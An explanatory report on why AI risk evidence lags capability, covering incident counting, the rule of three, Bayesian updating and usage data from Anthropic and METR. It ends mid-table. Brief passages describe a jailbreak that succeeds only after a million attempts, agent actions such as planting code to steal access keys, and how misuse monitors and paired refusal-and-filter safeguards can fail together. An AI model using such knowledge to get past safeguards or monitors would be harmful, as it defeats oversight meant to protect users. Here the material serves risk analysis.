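# What goes unobserved about AI risks when use lags behind capability

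## How evidence about AI risks arises, and why it depends on use

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data and can carry out many kinds of tasks, from answering questions to writing and running software. Most of the evidence about AI risks comes from what people have these models do, which differs from what the models can do.

The gap between what a model can do and how people use it can be wide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares that estimate with records from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The median stretch of work in those records, from when the model started until it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. Only about one stretch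 in a thousand lasted more than 42 minutes.

The five hours are how long a person would need, while the 45 seconds are how long the model ran, and a fast model can do a fair amount of human work in that time. METR also tested under ideal conditions, with no user interrupting and nothing at stake. Still, Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and called the difference a "deployment overhang".

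Both capability and use have grown since. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, by METR's November figures, the best models complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. According to a later Anthropic report on sessions up to April 2026, the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. So the gap between capability and use is real, but its size in any given month is uncertain.

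The distinction between capability and deployment matters for judging risk because a capability that nobody uses causes no harm and leaves no trace. Capability here means what a model can do when someone prompts it well and gives it the right tools and support. Deployment means putting a model to real use, whether by the public, a few selected customers or the staff of the company that built it.

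### How a risk becomes known

Some evidence about AI risks comes from users, who complain to the company or in public. Journalists, courts and regulators document incidents (events in which an AI system causes harm) and occasionally near misses, in which it almost does. Developers investigate misuse by finding accounts that seem to belong to fraudsters or hackers and working out what those people did with the model, and they sometimes publish their findings. Developers and their customers also watch how a released model behaves and what people do with it (post-deployment monitoring). Before release, developers and outside evaluators test what a model can do and how it tends to behave (pre-deployment evaluations).

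Of these, only the tests can produce evidence about a model that nobody has put to use yet, though controlled trials with volunteers, expert forecasts and theoretical argument can also do so. Everything else on the list needs real users to do the particular thing that carries the risk. For example, a million conversations about recipes contain almost no information about whether a model would help someone break into a power company.

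Tests are only a partial substitute for evidence from use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators mostly work in controlled environments, which leave out the dynamics of real use. A model can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions. They want monitoring after release to confirm that a system works as expected, catch unforeseen outputs, and find out what happens when people use it in new settings. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) adds that the most serious risks of advanced AI often don't emerge until after deployment, and that private companies hold most of the information about how the systems perform from then on. The claim about when risks emerge is hard to check, because when a test does catch a serious problem, the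 developer will usually fix it or hold the model back, so there is no incident to count.

Other industries partly avoid this problem by making reporting compulsory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that government monitoring in other industries finds medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. AI has few such requirements, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain systems to report serious incidents, but assigns no authority to pool the reports or share them with the public. California's law covers only a few leading developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. No other jurisdiction requires AI-specific reports. Public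 knowledge of AI incidents therefore depends largely on what newspapers happen to cover.

### Four factors behind every count

Suppose someone counts the recorded incidents of one kind of harm over a year. The number to expect is a product of four factors:

**expected recorded incidents = U × s × p × d**

U is the number of times people use the model, s is the share of those uses that involve the capability in question, and p is the chance that such a use causes harm. The last factor, d, is the chance that someone notices the harm, traces it to the model and reports it.

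The relevant exposure, U × s, is the number of uses in which the capability comes into play. The prevalence of a behaviour is the share of all uses in which it occurs. For a harm of this kind, prevalence is s × p.

Mengesha and colleagues make nearly the same separation, which they borrow from epidemiology. They argue that raw incident counts combine how readily people report incidents, how widely a system is used, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, where exposure means the opportunity for harm. The formula above splits exposure into total use and use of a particular capability, because the two can change independently. For example, a chatbot can gain a hundred million users without any of them asking it to run a laboratory.

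A low count can come from a low value of any of the four. In the table below, with invented numbers, four models each produce one recorded incident a year.

| Why the count is low | U | s | p | d | Recorded incidents | Actual harms | Harms once U is 1 billion and s is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people use the model | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
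| Users rarely exercise the capability | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harm rarely reaches the record | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm is unlikely | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Anyone who saw only the record would rate the four models as equally safe. Only the last would remain safer than the others as use grew. The first two will cause harm once more people use them, and the third already causes harm a thousand times a year.

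Because p measures harm per use, even a low p will produce many harms if there are enough uses. A model's p can also change, because it depends on the safeguards around the model and on who uses it. Later users may be clumsier or more hostile than the first ones.

In one real case, the factors moved in different directions. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. They started from OpenAI's report that in a given week about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is roughly s. The number of weekly American users of all such chatbots, which approximates U, rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. The share of these conversations in which ChatGPT gave an undesired response,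 which approximates p, fell from around 60% to around 8% over the same period.

Adding up the months, the researchers estimated 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which 2.4 million and 4 million went badly. So the chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses rose. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and when the researchers allowed for such uncertainties, they gave only a 59% probability to the conclusion that exposure had risen while harm per exposure fell. For 2024, the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news articles, held two matching entries, both suicides. Most of the other conversations presumably led to no injury that a journalist could have reported, but the gap between two entries and 2.4 million conversations gives some idea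 of how poorly such a count measures how often the behaviour occurs.

The factor d combines several stages. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as a funnel: someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognise AI as its cause, a record has to exist and survive, somebody has to pass it on, and it has to be picked up by a database and judged to be within scope. The losses multiply, so if half the cases that reached each of the six stages got through it, one in 64 would enter the database.

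The incidents that do get recorded are also a skewed sample. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that incident records, including its own, favour acute and legally visible events, while emotional dependence or slow persuasion rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. The collection contains no child's own account. Official channels don't make up for these omissions. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found no evidence of a serious-incident report in 82.9% of the cases where the EU's reporting rule would apply, and signs of continuous monitoring in only 9.4% of incidents. Some companies may well have monitored and reported without leaving a public record, but that would be of little help to an outsider trying to estimate d.

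### Three ways for use to lag behind capability

In the first kind of lag, which Anthropic calls deployment overhang, a model is open to everyone but people seldom use it for what it does best, so U is large and s is small. The lag comes partly from habit and partly from caution about letting software act unsupervised. Outsiders can at least study the model, since anyone with an account can try the capability and publish the result. The lag can also close without announcement, as users gain confidence or a new product makes a difficult capability easy to use.

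The second kind comes from staged release, in which a developer gives access in steps, from a few users to many. Here U is small by design. The early users may exercise the capability constantly, so s can be high, but the developer has picked them, often for their competence or good faith. A year without incidents among hospital researchers or security firms is decent evidence about those groups, but much weaker evidence about p among the general public, which includes people no developer would have picked.

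Finally, a developer may use a model only for its own work, which is called internal deployment. Leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. Use inside a company may be intense, so s is not necessarily low. The problem is d, because even if staff notice every mishap, the public record contains only what the company chooses to disclose or the law requires it to disclose. There are no outside customers to complain and no outside researchers to test the model. If the company then releases the model widely, exposure expands from one company to the whole world almost overnight.

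### Risks that nobody has seen and risks that do not exist yet

Wide use creates some AI risks. So far we have assumed instead that a model already has some tendency to cause harm, which more use or better reporting would reveal.

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Among the agents running on its models, Anthropic found a group that seemed to trade cryptocurrency on their own, though it could not tell whether the trades were real. If a hundred thousand copies of the same model respond to a dip in prices by selling at the same moment, they may cause the crash that each was trying to avoid. Watching one agent, for however long, would not reveal this risk, because one agent selling in a dip is harmless.

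In the formula, p now depends on U. At low use, p is zero or close to it, even with perfect reporting, and it rises as use spreads. A clean record from the early period is therefore accurate but provides no evidence about the later one.

Bengio and colleagues use the term systemic risks for those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, including disruption of labour markets. They also describe a risk that depends only partly on use. A small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can affect all of them. The fault may be present but unnoticed in every copy from the first day, and a good test could find it. But it can make hospitals and banks fail simultaneously only once both depend on the same model.

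Better reporting and closer monitoring help with a risk that exists but hasn't been seen. For a risk that doesn't exist yet, they can at best give early warning while use is growing. Anyone who wants to know sooner has to simulate widespread use or reason about it.

### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

Governments have to make decisions with this kind of evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems change quickly but evidence about their risks is slow to appear. Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

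Testing before release can provide evidence without users, but that evidence is limited by what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, meaning that performance in pre-deployment tests doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Some tests don't measure what they are supposed to, good scores may not carry over into practice, and nobody can think of every failure in advance. Bengio and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a search that finds no flaws, because testers with little time or limited access to a model often miss existing ones.

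Another problem with waiting follows from the formula. Evidence accumulates with relevant exposure, not with time alone, and that exposure is also what puts people at risk. A government that waits for data on a dangerous capability is therefore waiting for people to use it. If the developer keeps the model in-house, the government could wait for years and learn very little.

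## What a clean record can and cannot prove

Suppose nobody has recorded a case of some feared harm in a model's first year of use. How reassuring that is depends on how many chances the harm had to occur. Doctors have long faced the same question when judging surgical records. A surgeon with no deaths so far may be very good, or may have operated on only twelve people.

### The rule of three

Call each occasion on which the harm could occur a trial, and let p be the chance that it does. Assume that p is the same every time and that one trial has no influence on another. A single trial then passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

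**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is called a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were higher, at least one event would have occurred more than 95% of the time.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to this shortcut, the "rule of three", in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the surgeons had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to a patient's death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on how many patients each series included.

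Hanley and Lippman-Hand use the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given a new one to 167 patients without a serious reaction, so the bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a serious reaction.

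### Ten million conversations without a recorded harm

Suppose an AI model has held ten million conversations with no recorded harm of a particular kind, such as a successful break-in to a company's network. The rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate of harm per conversation. But if only one conversation in 10,000 uses the relevant capability, the record covers only 1,000 relevant uses, and the bound on harm per relevant use is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%.

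The smaller figure is a valid bound on recorded harm per conversation as long as people keep using the model for the same mix of things. But if a new product made the capability easy to use, relevant cases could grow from 1,000 to a million while the total stayed at ten million. Anyone relying on the smaller figure would then expect at most three harms, even though the bound per relevant use allows for up to 3,000.

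The record proves even less if some harms go unnoticed. If people would notice only one harm in ten, the 0.3% limit applies only to the harms they notice. The true rate could be as high as 3% with the same clean record, and a million relevant cases would then bring 30,000 harms.

These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts, and the real number of harms may be zero. But a large number wouldn't require an extreme assumption. If each relevant use had a 0.07% chance of causing harm, and every harm were noticed, there would be about a 50% chance of a clean record over 1,000 uses, yet a million uses would cause about 700 harms.

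A developer also has to estimate the two correction factors. It can estimate the share of relevant conversations by reading a sample, but it can't count the harms that nobody noticed. To estimate what share it misses, it can have staff stage misuse and see how often the monitors catch it, though real attackers may hide better than staff do.

### What breaks the calculation

Even the corrected bound is too low if the trials depend on one another. If the 1,000 relevant uses came from 50 people who each asked for much the same thing 20 times, the record is closer to 50 trials than to 1,000, and the bound rises to about 6%. Such dependence is especially likely with AI models because copies of a model are identical, so a request that gets a harmful answer from one copy will probably get it from many others.

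The formula also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, but attackers deliberately try new approaches. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) that looks ineffective after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million in real use. Once someone posts a working prompt online, p may jump from near 0 to near 1 for everyone who copies it.

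Developers also keep replacing the model. If the 1,000 relevant uses accumulated over ten months and a new version came out every two, the latest version has only about 200 uses, which gives a bound of 1.5%. Uses of earlier versions provide some evidence if the new one is similar. But developers release new models mostly because those models can do more, and the new capabilities have no record.

Finally, a count of harms doesn't measure their severity. If one capability leads to a single death in one of every 10,000 relevant uses, and another leads to a thousand deaths at the same rate, each has about a 90% chance of a clean record over 1,000 uses. People would accept a worse harm only at a lower rate, and showing that the rate is lower takes a longer record. Showing with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one in a million relevant uses takes three million uses without that harm.

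### How far a clean record should change someone's mind

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a risk, but people usually already have an opinion about the risk and want to know how much to revise it. They can use Bayes' rule, which compares how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

Consider a regulator who thinks there is a 20% chance that a capability is dangerous, in the sense that it causes harm at some fixed rate p each time somebody exercises it, and an 80% chance that it is harmless. A harmless capability is certain to leave a clean record. A dangerous one leaves a clean record over 1,000 relevant uses with probability (1 − pd)^1,000, where d is again the chance that a harm reaches the record. After seeing the clean record, the regulator should put the chance of danger at:

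**0.2 × (1 − pd)^1,000 ÷ [0.2 × (1 − pd)^1,000 + 0.8]**

The table gives the result for three harm rates.

| Harm rate if the capability is dangerous | Chance of danger after the clean record, d = 1 | Chance of danger after the clean record, d = 1 in 10 | Harms in a million relevant uses, if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001% | 8.4% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.4% | 18.4% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18.4% | 19.8% | 100 |

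A clean record over 1,000 relevant uses almost rules out a frequent harm that everyone would notice. For a rare harm that mostly goes unnoticed, the regulator should lower the estimated risk only from 20% to 19.8%. A regulator who mistook all ten million conversations for relevant ones would conclude that there was almost no danger.

In practice, people consider many rates possible, and when no events have been observed, their starting opinion strongly affects their conclusion. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) imagine a doctor who expects the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, this doctor's 95% limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. The sixteenfold difference comes entirely from what the doctor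 believed beforehand.

That criticism is fair, because the rule of three ignores everything except the count. It helps less with AI, because a new capability has no predecessor with a known rate to compare it with. Tests before release can supply some of the missing knowledge. Without them, the conclusion depends mostly on an optimistic starting opinion, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of driverless cars, warns that such optimism can enter the calculation unnoticed.

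Assuming the worst isn't always the cautious choice either. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several of these bounds. Winkler and colleagues give an example in which a pessimistic bound makes a real danger look less likely. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder came to about 2% when they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, but about 5% when they used their own best estimate of that rate. A company whose misuse monitor has never raised a false alarm will be in a similar position when the first alarm comes. If it assumes the worst about the monitor's false-alarm rate, it will be too quick to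 dismiss the warning.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same problem with software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs that control systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. Under strict requirements, such a program must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and a test of 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

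Fixing bugs and projecting the improvement forward doesn't avoid the need for impractically long testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

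It also doesn't help to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. If their failures are correlated, the true figure could be once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rate of a model's refusals by the failure rate of a separate filter assumes that the two fail independently, but a well-disguised request may get past both.

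Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that scientific evidence can support only "relatively modest" claims of reliability.

The comparison overstates the difficulty of testing AI in one respect. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they run in service. If a program receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3. Developers can similarly speed up the testing of a language model by putting millions of questions to many copies at once. In other respects, AI is harder to test. Flight software has a specification that determines whether each output is right, but nobody can write down in advance the correct response to everything a user might say to a chatbot. People also deliberately search for inputs that make chatbots fail, which doesn't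 normally happen with an aircraft's computer.

The rule of three also applies to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Showing that their death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers, allowing for some deaths, would take the same fleet 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Showing that their rate of reported injuries was no higher would take only 3.9 million miles without one, or about two months, because injuries are much more common than deaths.

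Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Since then, many of the miles have come from carrying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June. Compared with human drivers, they were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a separate study from the American road-safety institute IIHS, covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

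Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. Its mileage has almost reached RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries.

Evidence builds up quickly for self-driving cars because every mile tests the same ability that creates the risk. Operators must report every crash that injures someone, and human drivers provide a benchmark. None of this is true of a chatbot that might help with a cyberattack. A car crash also does limited harm, so a city can allow a small fleet on its streets and learn from what goes wrong. That approach makes little sense for harms that would be intolerable even once.

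### Billions of uneventful uses

A sceptic might reply that ten million conversations is now a small fraction of AI use. If one use in 10,000 is relevant, a billion uses contain 100,000 relevant ones, and the bound falls to 3 in 100,000. The sceptic might add that criminals have had years to try, so if AI models made catastrophes easy, surely somebody would have caused one.

Billions of uneventful uses are excellent evidence against many risks, provided that ordinary use can trigger the harm, that the harm shows up quickly, and that people connect it with the model. If a chatbot insulted one in every thousand people who asked it about train times, its maker would soon hear about it.

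A clean record is some reassurance when many people have tried to cause a harm and failed. It is much weaker evidence when hardly anyone has tried, because the results could be different once more people, or more capable people, do.

For catastrophes, the bound that matters most is the one on the expected number of events per year, and extra use doesn't tighten it. After a year with no events, the 95% upper bound for another year like it is three, whether the year contained a million uses or a trillion. More uses lower the bound on the risk per use, but that bound is then multiplied by proportionally more uses. Three events a year would be a very low rate for stolen passwords but a disastrous one for engineered pandemics. Lowering the bound to one event per decade would take thirty clean years with the same model and the same pattern of use. The true rate of engineered pandemics is surely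 far lower than three a year, because very few people want to start one and the laboratory work is hard, but both of those reasons come from outside the record.

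## Usage data: how far use lags behind capability

The bounds in the last section depend on how many uses exercise a particular capability, and usually only the company that runs the model can count them. Anthropic made an early attempt to do so in February 2026, in the study of AI agents that the term "deployment overhang" comes from.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic drew on data from Claude Code and from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, Anthropic could follow each session from start to finish, but nearly all of those sessions are about software. From the API, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as running code or sending an email. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sessions, so it didn't know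 what larger job each action belonged to.

Anthropic calls each stretch of work in Claude Code a turn. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that better models were not the only cause and users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. If so, existing models could have handled longer jobs earlier. Anthropic's inference is plausible but not certain, because users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, and that delay could make the effect of a new model look gradual. After mid-January the longest turns got slightly shorter. Anthropic's main guesses were that a doubling of the user base had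 changed the mix of sessions, and that people had gone back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

People also supervise the tool differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving any of its steps in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes both changes to users watching for trouble instead of approving every step. Some users may just have taken a while to change the default setting, which requires approval for each action.

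Anthropic had Claude classify each tool call in the API sample. Nearly half were software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. About 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These involvement figures are probably too high, because Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it sometimes reported a human where there was none.

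Claude also rated groups of similar actions for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. The riskiest included planting hidden code to steal access keys (6.0), moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). Anthropic suspects that many of the security-related actions were tests rather than real attacks, but it couldn't confirm this. It also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work afterwards, or what people do with other companies' models.

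To protect privacy, Anthropic's system discards any group of actions that too few customers perform, so the study can miss rare risks. If three customers were using Claude for something extremely dangerous, the study would not have picked it up.

### What METR's five hours mean

METR calls its five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it arrives at one. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt the same tasks several times each, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the curve is:

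**chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^b]**

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. An 80% success rate requires shorter tasks. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Human hours measure only a task's difficulty here, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast would finish a five-hour task in an hour, not much longer than the longest Claude Code turns, which last 45 minutes. A long job can also consist of many short turns, since a turn ends whenever Claude asks a question. The lag is therefore smaller than comparing five hours with 45 seconds suggests, although the two figures aren't enough to work out by how much.

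METR's tasks are also unlike most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people METR hires have never seen the project, so a five-hour task would take a new contractor five hours, but perhaps much less for someone who knew the code. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near a model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

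Time horizons have grown faster than even close observers expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40. Seven weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November the best models had time horizons of about a working week, close to the top of her range.

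The estimates also became less certain as models improved. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models, and a test that a model nearly always passes can't measure how much the model has improved. METR has since added much longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same holds for the November estimate of a 40-hour week, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

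Equal multiples on this scale aren't equal steps in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Where use is thin

In figures Anthropic (2026) published in June, computing and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of American jobs, while management accounts for 4% of sessions and 7% of jobs. Managers do use Claude, and made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but apparently mostly for things other than managing. Construction, transport and food preparation hardly appear in the data.

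Low use in construction is weak evidence of a lag, because a chatbot can't lay bricks. The relevant fields are those where models do well on tests but people seldom let them act. METR has found rapid exponential growth in time horizons outside software too, though the horizons differ widely between fields. Yet in the API sample, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for at most a few percent of agents' actions. Anthropic suggests that law, medicine and finance may adopt agents more slowly because the work is harder to check. For example, checking a legal argument takes another lawyer, while a programmer can test code by running it.

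Evaluators test cybersecurity heavily, and it is one of the three main subjects in METR's task set. Usage data provides little evidence about it, and many of the apparent attacks in Anthropic's data may have been tests rather than real use.

Adoption statistics tend to hide this lag. Stanford HAI's latest AI Index puts enterprise adoption at 88%, according to VentureBeat. A firm that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings counts as an adopter just as much as one that lets agents pay its invoices.

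How much people delegate also depends on the product. Anthropic rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how much the model decided on its own, and Claude Code scored higher than the ordinary chat and office products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. People typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth to write a blog post in chat, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users choose the strongest models more often, but a somewhat smaller difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model. A developer could therefore make its agents considerably more autonomous by moving people to a different product, without improving the model.

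### Whether the capability is overstated

Another possible explanation for the lag is that people give AI models short, closely supervised tasks because the models are bad at long ones. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, share Anthropic's view that models can do more than people ask of them. All three sell AI, so the claim is worth checking against real work.

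Trials in real work give the objection considerable support. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* summarises a METR trial of early-2025 models in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. Those models are now very old, but newer ones have trouble too. In November, the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

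Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers find similar problems when they use agents themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company's researchers gave agents tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful ones needed a human to step in at least once. Many of those would have counted as failures on a benchmark that allows no human help.

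In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes the objection with the largest numbers. He compared benchmark-based horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how often models succeed at tasks of different lengths. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available in September, he put the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI. That estimate implies an agent at OpenAI could do only about 12 minutes' worth of human work with 80% reliability.

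Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from scores on Epoch's index, not METR measurements, and he acknowledges the criticism that the index may not be the best measure. He also discusses the criticism that some requests at work are impossible to fulfill. Even if these problems inflated the ratio of 33 by a factor of five, the benchmark-based estimate would still be more than six times too long.

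For reliable, unsupervised office work, then, the objection is largely right, and much of the apparent lag is probably just caution about tools that fail often. But some of it comes from users. In a March 2026 Anthropic report described by PPC Land, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for task type and model choice. Practice presumably helps, although people who failed a lot may also have given up before six months.

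The objection is much weaker as a reason not to worry about dangerous capabilities. Office work requires an agent to be right nearly every time, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Independence is a generous assumption, since GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and retrying would not have helped. Retrying also requires that failures have minor consequences and that success is easy to recognise, which is more true of breaking into a server than of growing a virus.

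Unreliability is also a danger. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one of every five jobs does little damage when someone checks each step. If people stop checking because a product is more convenient, the same agent will do much more damage. So evidence that models perform worse in use than on benchmarks should lower estimates of what a malicious user can achieve but raise estimates of how many accidents careless users will have.

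### Whether slow adoption leaves time to learn

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a technology changes society only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, and that adoption of technologies such as electricity took decades. They expect particular caution in fields where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, the lag is a safety margin because problems will show up while use is still limited, leaving time to fix them.

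This argument has a lot of merit. Agents remain rare in medicine and finance, and a hospital that wants software to prescribe drugs will first have to satisfy doctors, insurers and regulators. But the argument depends on use growing slowly, and use has grown extremely fast where people have easy access to agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the spread of Codex, the company's tool for delegating work to agents. The table combines some of the paper's figures with others from OpenAI's research division and from Anthropic. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

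| Measure of use | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
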